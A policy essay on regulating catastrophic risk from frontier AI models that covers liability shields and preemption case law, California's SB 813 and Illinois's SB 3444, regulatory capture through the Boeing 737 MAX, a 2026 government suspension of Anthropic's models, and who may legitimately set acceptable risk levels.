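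How much approval protects a company from lawsuits depends on the depth of the review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker part that the FDA had merely found equivalent to an older one. FDA staff spent about 20 hours on that kind of review and about 1,200 on a full approval. A quick government test of an AI model might therefore protect its developer less than a full review of a safety case.

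A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a musician's suit against a drugmaker even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. She had lost much of her arm because of an injection of the company's anti-nausea drug. Congress had passed a preemption clause for medical devices but not for drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. But in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred similar suits against makers of generic drugs, because federal law didn't let them change their labels on their own. An AI developer that needed its regulator's consent for every new filter could make the same argument. Legislators could prevent this by letting developers strengthen their safeguards without permission.

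The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This defence would probably fail for a model on public sale, because the government didn't order or specify it, but might succeed for one built to the Defense Department's specifications.

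A legislature can also create a safe harbour, which protects any company that meets a stated standard. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan protected drug makers from most injury suits if the FDA had approved the drug, unless they had deceived or bribed the agency.

Finally, a legislature can cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, although a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Today reactor owners provide the money themselves, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each buys insurance, and all of them contribute after a large accident. After a serious enough accident, they also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to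 prove negligence.

A similar cap for AI might combine $500 million of insurance with $500 million from each of five developers, for a total of $3 billion.

| Rule | What the families have to prove | Developer and its insurer pay | Others pay | Families' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence | Negligence | Up to $6 billion | Nothing | At least $4 billion |
| Preemption, as in *Riegel* | A breach of the agency's rules | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |
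| Government contractor defence, if it applies | A departure from the specifications or a hidden danger | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Safe harbour for everything except intentional misconduct | Intent | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Cap, without proof of fault | That the model contributed to the deaths | $1 billion | $2 billion from the other developers | $7 billion |

In the three rows where the developer pays nothing, the table assumes the families can't prove what the rule requires. If their chance of proving negligence is below one half, they would receive more on average under the cap than under the ordinary rule, because the cap gives them a certain $3 billion instead of a possible $6 billion.

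The families probably couldn't recover the rest from the agency. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred suits against the government over the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an airliner that caught fire in flight. Officials can therefore accept a risk on the public's behalf, and the government doesn't have to compensate the victims.

### California's SB 813

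California's legislature considered a safe harbour for AI in early drafts of SB 813 and then dropped it. The bill that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced offered certified developers "certain legal protections". In the March 2025 version, certification gave a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The certifying body might lose its state designation, but that would not help the family.

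McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful until the victims produced evidence that it had not. In the pathogen example, internal messages about the unused filter might be enough. According to Plural Policy, a Senate committee held back that version in May 2025.

By January 2026, California's SB 813 had no liability protection. TechNet, a trade group that had opposed it from the start, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

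SB 813 became law in September 2026. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows standards identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. After nearly 18 months, legislators therefore settled on something close to the ordinary rule and applied it to voluntary audits. The one concession to developers is that failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself create liability, whereas breaking a mandatory safety rule often counts as negligence in itself. Under the law, the state also endorses no model, so a developer can hardly claim that California authorised its risk.

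### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers broad protection from liability without requiring any certification. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Developers that had published safety and transparency reports would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Quartz (2026) lists these harms as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The protection would cover models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

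The accounts of the bill mention no official or auditor who would have to accept the reports. A developer could therefore choose its own level of risk, check its own work and still avoid most liability for a catastrophe. The protection would also apply only to the most severe harms. A careless developer whose model enabled a cyberattack could owe $990 million if the attack killed 99 hospital patients, but might owe nothing if it killed 100. In the pathogen example, the families would have to prove that leaving out the filter was reckless, which is harder than proving that it was careless.

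OpenAI backed the bill, which several policy experts considered more extreme than bills the company had supported before, according to a Wired report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

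SB 3444 was still in the Illinois Senate in April. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits and which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

### Preemption in Congress

A federal law could limit lawsuits in every state, even if its sponsors were mainly concerned with conflicting state regulations. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but would allow laws of "general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the families' claim would probably survive. A developer could still argue that a verdict about how it trained its model amounts to a state rule on development.

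Whether approval blocks lawsuits could depend on a few words in the statute. The Court held that "requirements" included jury verdicts in *Riegel*, but that "law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute did not in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Even a clause that preserves lawsuits may not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court barred a suit over a missing airbag despite such a clause, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. A numeric risk limit would also let developers choose their safeguards. A developer could use *Geier* to argue that a jury must not hold it liable for that choice, so Congress would have to clearly rule out that argument to preserve such suits.

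Later proposals differ on how much state law to displace. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption clause in the "Frontier AI Act" (apparently the FRONTIER Act), saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. The rewritten bill would probably not displace the families' claim, because a verdict requiring more care than federal law does would be stricter than that law.

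In June, Amodei wanted preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to act on matters outside a federal law's safety functions. By November, he wanted any federal bill to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wrote, as thezvi quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". His position deserves some weight because Anthropic would benefit from that protection. But he would hold companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary rule. Under that rule, if Anthropic had installed the filter and taken every other reasonable precaution, the families would bear the whole loss from any attack that still succeeded.

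### The case for a shield

Supporters of a liability shield want developers to know in advance what the law expects of them. After an attack that killed 1,000 people, jurors might think any risk was unreasonable, and juries in different states could demand different safeguards. Justice Antonin Scalia similarly argued in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped. An agency can consider both. If it has accepted a risk for the sake of medical research, a jury that hears only from the bereaved may judge that decision poorly.

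In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compares a model developer to a man who discovers a spring that makes people intelligent and sells its water. He thinks the man clearly shouldn't be liable for everything his customers do with their intelligence. Ball accepts that courts might eventually limit liability to egregious conduct, but doubts that injury law works so neatly in practice.

A shield also gives developers a reason to agree to a voluntary review. Without one, a cautious company might decline, because the review may produce a written list of the model's faults that victims' lawyers could later use in court. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier, presented the bill as a way to align safety with business incentives. This argument for a shield is much weaker when the law makes review compulsory.

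The argument about juries is also incomplete, because an award of damages doesn't ban the model. The developer can keep it on the market and pass the cost of liability on to the customers who benefit from the model. A government could therefore accept a risk of 1 in 5,000 because of the model's benefits and still require the developer to compensate victims.

### What a shield takes away

A liability shield weakens the incentive to be careful, as the unused filter shows. If the families were certain to win, installing the filter would reduce the developer's expected damages by 0.0001 × $6 billion = $600,000 a year. If they had an even chance, it would save $300,000. Either figure exceeds the filter's cost of $200,000, so a company that only wanted to save money would install it. With a complete shield, the filter would save the company nothing, and it would have no financial reason to do more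 than the agency's minimum.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same objection to SB 813. It expected developers to have little economic reason to look for new dangers once they had a certificate. Companies that used a certified model would even have a reason not to look, because knowing about a danger might help prove intent. An approval is also based on what officials knew when they granted it. If attackers found a new way past the safeguards a month later, the developer would probably know before officials did.

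The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts can already credit a company for following a good standard. If so, a liability shield would matter most when the standard was poor.

Congress could compensate victims while shielding companies from lawsuits. In 1986 it created a fund for people injured by childhood vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose, and restricted suits against the manufacturers. A similar levy on AI developers could compensate victims' families without a trial over fault. But a developer would pay the same flat levy whether or not it used a safety filter. Officials would have to estimate each developer's risk and charge riskier ones more to restore the incentive to use one.

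### Leaving the price to courts and insurers

Some people would rather rely on liability than on government approval. Developers would pay for the harm they caused and buy insurance against it, and insurers would charge more when safeguards were weak. A 1 in 5,000 chance of a $10 billion loss would cost $2 million a year to insure, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The filter would cost $200,000 and halve that price, saving the developer $1 million. No official would set an acceptable level of risk, and a developer could take as much risk as it was willing to pay for.

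Liability gives a developer enough financial reason to prevent a catastrophe only if the developer and its insurers can pay for the harm. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the pandemic would cause $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect liability to cost it only $10 million a year, 1% of the expected harm. It would have no financial reason to buy a safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year.

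Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers limit what they cover. They offered only $60 million per reactor in 1957, and many stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks until Congress agreed to share the losses. They would also have to set premiums for AI catastrophes using the same unreliable estimates that regulators have.

Weil has suggested in his academic work that courts award extra damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the likelihood and size of a disaster that never happened, and some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first.

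Amodei and thezvi want liability alongside regulation because they don't think liability is enough by itself. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants both AI liability rules and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. With both in place, a regulator could restrict the model with the $10 trillion risk, whose developer could never pay for the damage, while the threat of a lawsuit would encourage developers to install cheap filters that officials hadn't thought to require.

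## Whether industry or politicians would bend the standard

If a government can halt a frontier model, other people will try to use that power. One danger is regulatory capture, in which developers persuade officials to accept more risk than the public would, or to write rules that mainly burden smaller rivals. Another is that politicians use the power to punish a company they dislike or to influence what its models tell people. Protecting against one danger can increase the other, because the wide discretion that lets an official stand up to a powerful company also lets the official bully it.

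### How companies could shape the standard

Companies can capture a regulator without bribery, by choosing which evidence it sees. In the pathogen example, the developer might show officials tests in which its safeguards stopped nine misuse attempts in ten and leave out tests in which they stopped seven. Officials might then think the risk was only a third of its true size. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits that description well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even honest regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do.

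People also move between government and AI companies. According to *Both eyes open* (2023), people qualified to regulate AI could often work for its developers instead, so regulators and companies may come to share the same blind spots. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion article hostile to Anthropic, notes that the company has hired two former Biden administration officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials who hope for a similar job have a reason not to anger a future employer, though neither appointment is evidence of a bargain.

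Officials who lack evidence may copy what large companies already do. If every large developer's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, a law requiring nine in ten would cost those companies almost nothing. It would also legally approve a risk of 1 in 5,000 without anyone asking whether that was low enough.

Compliance costs can also keep competitors out. If a safety case and outside testing cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales but 20% for one with $100 million. James Czerniawski makes this argument in The Blaze (2026) and adds that large firms can influence common standards more easily than new ones.

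*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studied such mechanisms through 17 anonymous interviews in early 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and the team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. They named agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials discuss, in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and control of information in nine. Agenda-setting includes promoting a company's own safety framework as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want regulation to match their existing practices, so that they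 avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

Most of the experts worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that protect established companies. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most also didn't believe that companies had already captured US policy. Seventeen interviews are enough to identify plausible routes to capture, but not to measure how often companies succeed. The interviews also took place before any US state had passed a law like SB 53.

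In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage of large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 27 established patterns of capture, and methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are better evidence of what companies tried than of what they achieved, because a journalist can rarely tell what a rule would have contained without the lobbying.

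### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX traced how Boeing's judgements weakened a safety standard. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

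The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit applies only to "catastrophic" failures. Under its guidance, a "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That rating allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than a "catastrophic" rating would have, without any change to the FAA's limits.

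Boeing had evidence that the assumption was wrong. In a simulator test described in the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. It also had a reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who did the delegated checking reported undue pressure.

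The FAA could have caught the error if its staff had understood the system. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. Soon after that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed three months later.

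Delegation isn't necessarily the problem. Manufacturers have checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf for decades, and flying became extremely safe over that time. The agency could never have done all the work alone. In 2020 Congress kept the system but barred the FAA from delegating checks on critical design features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human responses. An AI regulator could let companies run tests but decide for itself how many people attempt attacks in those tests and how skilled they are.

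### Whether Anthropic wants rules that favour Anthropic

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He calls pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

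The most specific complaint is about which companies would have to comply. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He says leading models use about 100 times as much (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). If the cost of training rises in proportion to computing power, a law meant for companies that spend $1 billion on a model would also cover those that spend $10 million. The expert who dismissed barriers to entry in 2024 was thinking of the companies that spend $1 billion. Hot Air (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", which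 is hard to reconcile with the draft as Sacks describes it.

Hot Air also claims that the organisations likely to evaluate models have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. It gives no example of an evaluator treating Anthropic leniently. Still, AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator that shares a company's beliefs about the risks may miss the same dangers as the company, even if it doesn't intend to favour it.

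Anthropic's proposals would restrict the company too. Officials could block its training runs as well as its rivals', and the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require is several times longer than the one Anthropic plans to try. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. A critic quoted by Hot Air suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule, and outsiders can't easily check the reason for the delay.

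A delay that binds every American developer would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than delaying alone. Chinese developers would gain on American ones in the meantime, although Amodei also wants to slow them by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company that only wanted protection would also be unlikely to ask for continued liability and for states' freedom to go further, as Amodei does.

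The charge is therefore much stronger against the computing threshold than against the proposals as a whole. Congress could raise the threshold to SB 53's 10^26, or use a spending test, and keep the rest. None of these critics shows that Amodei's plan would permit more catastrophic risk than current law does. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety experts who want stricter rules argue instead that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Both complaints could be right, since a law can burden small companies and still be too lenient with the largest.

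Accusing others of capture can also serve a company's interests. The LessWrong page *reverse regulatory capture* describes how industry interests use the accusation to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that make it. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so rules that burden start-ups may affect his own business. Amodei calls equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world". Legislators can ask what each proposed rule would cost and whom it would protect without deciding whose motives are purer.

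### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

The government's June order against Anthropic raises the opposite worry, that officials might use safety powers for other ends. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

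According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials described the bypass that worried them only verbally. Anthropic understood that the bypass mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said that other public models could do the same. Government testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied across the industry. In the pathogen example, a rule that strict would block the developer even if its safeguards let through only one attempt in 4,000. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no evidence to compare with Anthropic's account.

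On 26 June officials allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Mythos and Fable returned for other customers on 1 July, after officials lifted the remaining controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although no statute required such approval. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these and future models (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but none of those promises specifies how much risk is acceptable.

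Engadget cites earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about ways to bypass the safeguards, which would explain the order as a security measure. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In January the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million deal because the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later called it a "supply chain risk" (Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*). No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but without published reasons, officials who acted in good faith can't prove that they did.

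To support its warning about pressure on lawful speech, the Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice, while also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A company facing both might change its model's political answers to improve its chances in the safety investigation, without any official having to ask. Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court, since some legal challenges remain open, but a lawsuit is a slow remedy for a company whose main products are offline.

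Sacks expects Democrats to abuse approval in a similar way, predicting in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) that regulators would hold up models until developers dealt with supposed misinformation. The pending catastrophic-risk bills would authorise far less than that. Anyone who fears such abuse from one party should still want limits that bind both, because a new administration inherits the old one's powers.

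Pressure could also come from other industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among those whose income AI threatens. They could urge a central regulator to hold back a model on safety grounds when their real concern was competition.

### Which design is easiest to bend

Ratification is the option most open to industry influence. The developer chooses the risk level and supplies most of the evidence, and officials who object can't stop the release. Officials face few immediate consequences for endorsing a risk of 1 in 5,000, and the company can then show the endorsement to customers and courts. Politicians have less power to exploit under ratification, because a company can ignore their refusal.

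Case-by-case approval gives politicians far more leverage. A developer with a finished model loses revenue every day it waits, so it may agree to demands that have little to do with safety. Officials who never state a level can also favour one company over another without anyone noticing. Approval also gives companies repeated private meetings in which to win over the same few officials. Approval without a published standard is therefore the design most exposed to pressure from politicians and industry.

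A published number is harder to bend, because a company has to argue for a laxer one in public and officials have to treat rivals alike. But the 737 MAX shows how a company can weaken a limit without changing it. Suppose the legal limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, half the pathogen model's present risk. If the developer persuades officials that serious attempts happen once every ten years instead of every five, the model's estimated risk falls to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, and it complies with no change to its safeguards. Prescribing the shared assumptions, as the Dutch government does for industrial sites, would make this harder.

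### What could keep officials and companies honest

Publishing the reasons for decisions would make it easier to spot industry or politicians bending the standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export rules for encryption long stated the key lengths they covered while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants reviewers of AI models to do the same, give written reasons for each decision and choose from a fixed list of outcomes. Semafor partly defends secrecy in federal testing on the grounds that officials don't yet have a settled method to reveal. But officials could say so publicly and still publish the rules for restricting a model.

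De Mooy would also let a model go ahead if reviewers missed their deadline, unless they invoked a specific legal power. That would stop officials from using delay as a threat, but it would help a company that can overwhelm a small agency with paperwork. Such a deadline would be safe only if the agency had enough staff.

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the organisations that study and audit AI, and more technical expertise in government. The US Food and Drug Administration renegotiates the fees that pay for much of its reviewing with drug companies every five years, which gives those companies influence over the agency. Congress could reduce that kind of influence over an AI regulator by writing a fixed levy on developers into law, but politicians could still cut the regulator's budget or change its leaders.

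Cooling-off periods, which bar officials for a year or two from joining companies they regulated, would make it harder for companies to reward lenient decisions with jobs. They would also discourage people from applying for government jobs in a field where few have the right skills. Wei and colleagues accept that governments must balance such limits against their need for expertise, and suggest better pay and working conditions for officials.

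Court review mainly protects against political misuse, since a developer won't sue over a standard that suits it. Review also has to be fast, because the June order ended before an ordinary lawsuit could have made much progress. Freedom Bunker reports that senators were negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge its use in federal court. That right to challenge would be more useful if courts had to hear such cases within days.

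Using several assessors can make a wrongful pass more or less likely, depending on whether the developer can choose among them. Suppose three assessors each have a one in five chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer needs only one approval, the chance that the model passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If it needs all three, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. *Both eyes open* suggests that a market with many private regulators would resist capture better than a single public one, but its model doesn't test this. Assessors who trained together and hope for jobs at the same companies would tend to make the same mistakes, so three of them might catch little more than one would.

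## Whether a government's decision makes the risk legitimate, and for whom

Even an agency that resists pressure from industry and politicians would have to explain why its decisions should bind the people they put at risk. Suppose honest, competent officials accept the pathogen model's yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. A family that would have refused can ask what right those officials have to accept it for them. The decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have good reason to go along. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but said developers and public authorities had the most responsibility for dealing with them.

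### Imposing a risk on other people

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving, because every driver endangers pedestrians. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because most people benefit from roads. A large total benefit isn't enough, because a gain to one person doesn't justify endangering another. The FRONTIER Act's test weighs a model's benefits against its risk, but doesn't require that the risk be part of a fair system that works to the advantage of each person exposed to it.

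If a life is valued at $10 million, the pathogen model's average of 0.2 deaths a year costs each American about 0.6 cents a year. Slightly better medicines would outweigh that cost, so the model could pass Hansson's test in a country where most people can get those medicines. At the same value per life, a 1% yearly chance of extinction would cost each person $100,000 a year, and few people could expect AI to benefit them that much.

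A government can do more than a company to make the system fair, for example by taxing developers' profits and compensating victims. But it can't ask everyone's permission. Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that requiring individual consent to collective risks would give each person a veto, so almost nothing could go ahead. Elections let a society act without unanimous agreement.

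*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, questions whether there is an acceptable level of risk at all. People choose between options that have costs and benefits as well as risks, so how much risk they accept depends on the alternatives. Somebody might accept a 1-in-5,000 risk from the pathogen model if the only alternative were to lose its medical benefits, but reject it if access could be limited to vetted laboratories. A company will mostly consider options it can sell. A government could also pay for vaccines or make DNA suppliers screen their orders, but outsiders can judge its choice only if it publishes the options it rejected. The book's argument also implies that a government should revise any risk level it sets when better alternatives appear.

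### Secrecy, experts and single officials

A government's decision can have four advantages over a company board's: authority from an election, published reasons, a right for the people affected to challenge it, and a chance to remove whoever made it. How many of these advantages it has depends on how the government decides.

| Advantage | Secret decision | Decision by appointed experts | Decision by one official |
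|---|---|---|---|
| Authority from an election | Weak, because voters can't know what they are authorising | Indirect, through the politicians who defined the experts' task | Direct if voters elected the official |
| Published reasons | Lost | Can survive, though few people may follow them | Only if the law requires them |
| Right of challenge | Lost for the public, though the developer may still have it | Can survive | Only if the law provides it |
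| Removal | Lost in practice | Indirect | Clear, because voters know whom to blame |

Voters' power to remove a government is a weak check on the catastrophic risk it accepts. If a government accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 and stays in office for five years, the chance that the catastrophe happens during its term is only about 1 in 1,000. Voters who wait for a disaster would therefore almost never punish a reckless decision. To hold the government accountable, they have to judge the level of risk itself, which they can't do if officials don't publish their standard, as is the case under Executive Order 14409.

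Relying on experts does less damage to legitimacy if politicians still decide how much risk is acceptable. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and a Bank of England committee chooses the interest rate to meet it. The Commons committee wants a similar division of work between ministers and the AI Security Institute. If experts also chose the risk level, voters could remove the politicians who appointed them but not the experts themselves.

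President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press (2026). A president has a more direct mandate than any agency, and voters know whom to blame. But Trump can't be elected again, so voters can't hold him accountable at another election. A president can also accept a risk without first persuading anyone, while a legislature has to defend its choice against an opposition.

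### What experts said about who should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set thresholds. They invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of them took part in September and October 2024. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of participants. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and between 126 and 128 people answered the five about who should set thresholds.

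| Thresholds should be set… | Average score |
|---|---|
| "solely by AI companies" | −1.43 |
| "currently … solely by AI companies, but eventually by governments" | −1.03 |
| "solely by governments" | −0.42 |
| "by governments AND AI companies" | −0.03 |
| "by stakeholder panels" | 1.08 |

The experts rejected company control much more firmly than government control, even as a temporary arrangement. But the result for governments is hard to interpret because the statement included the word "solely", so somebody who wanted a parliament to decide after hearing from companies and scientists might have disagreed with it. The experts also agreed that authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). The items covered every kind of threshold, including capability thresholds and limits on computing power, so they don't isolate the question of how much risk to accept.

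The survey described the favoured panels as including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, but didn't specify who would choose the members or how they would settle disagreements. Voters couldn't remove such a panel. Companies would have seats on it, although the experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). A panel that published its advice and left the decision to a minister would avoid most of these problems.

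The experts wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) and the people most affected (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask voters how often a filter fails, but a weaker reason to exclude them from deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research. A citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears evidence before making recommendations, can help with such questions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners before recommending changes to abortion law, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum.

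Schuett and colleagues also report on a public consultation held on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It had six open questions, including one about what strategies governments or companies could use to set thresholds. Only 45 people took part, among them well-known specialists such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Twelve stressed the importance of expert assessment, and eight stressed the importance of consulting the public. Their responses are a source of arguments, but the group was too small and self-selected to show what the public would accept.

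### What the public will accept

Pollsters more often ask whether governments should regulate AI than how much risk is acceptable. One exception is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by Noetel's team, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts a passenger's risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight. It also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI for ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

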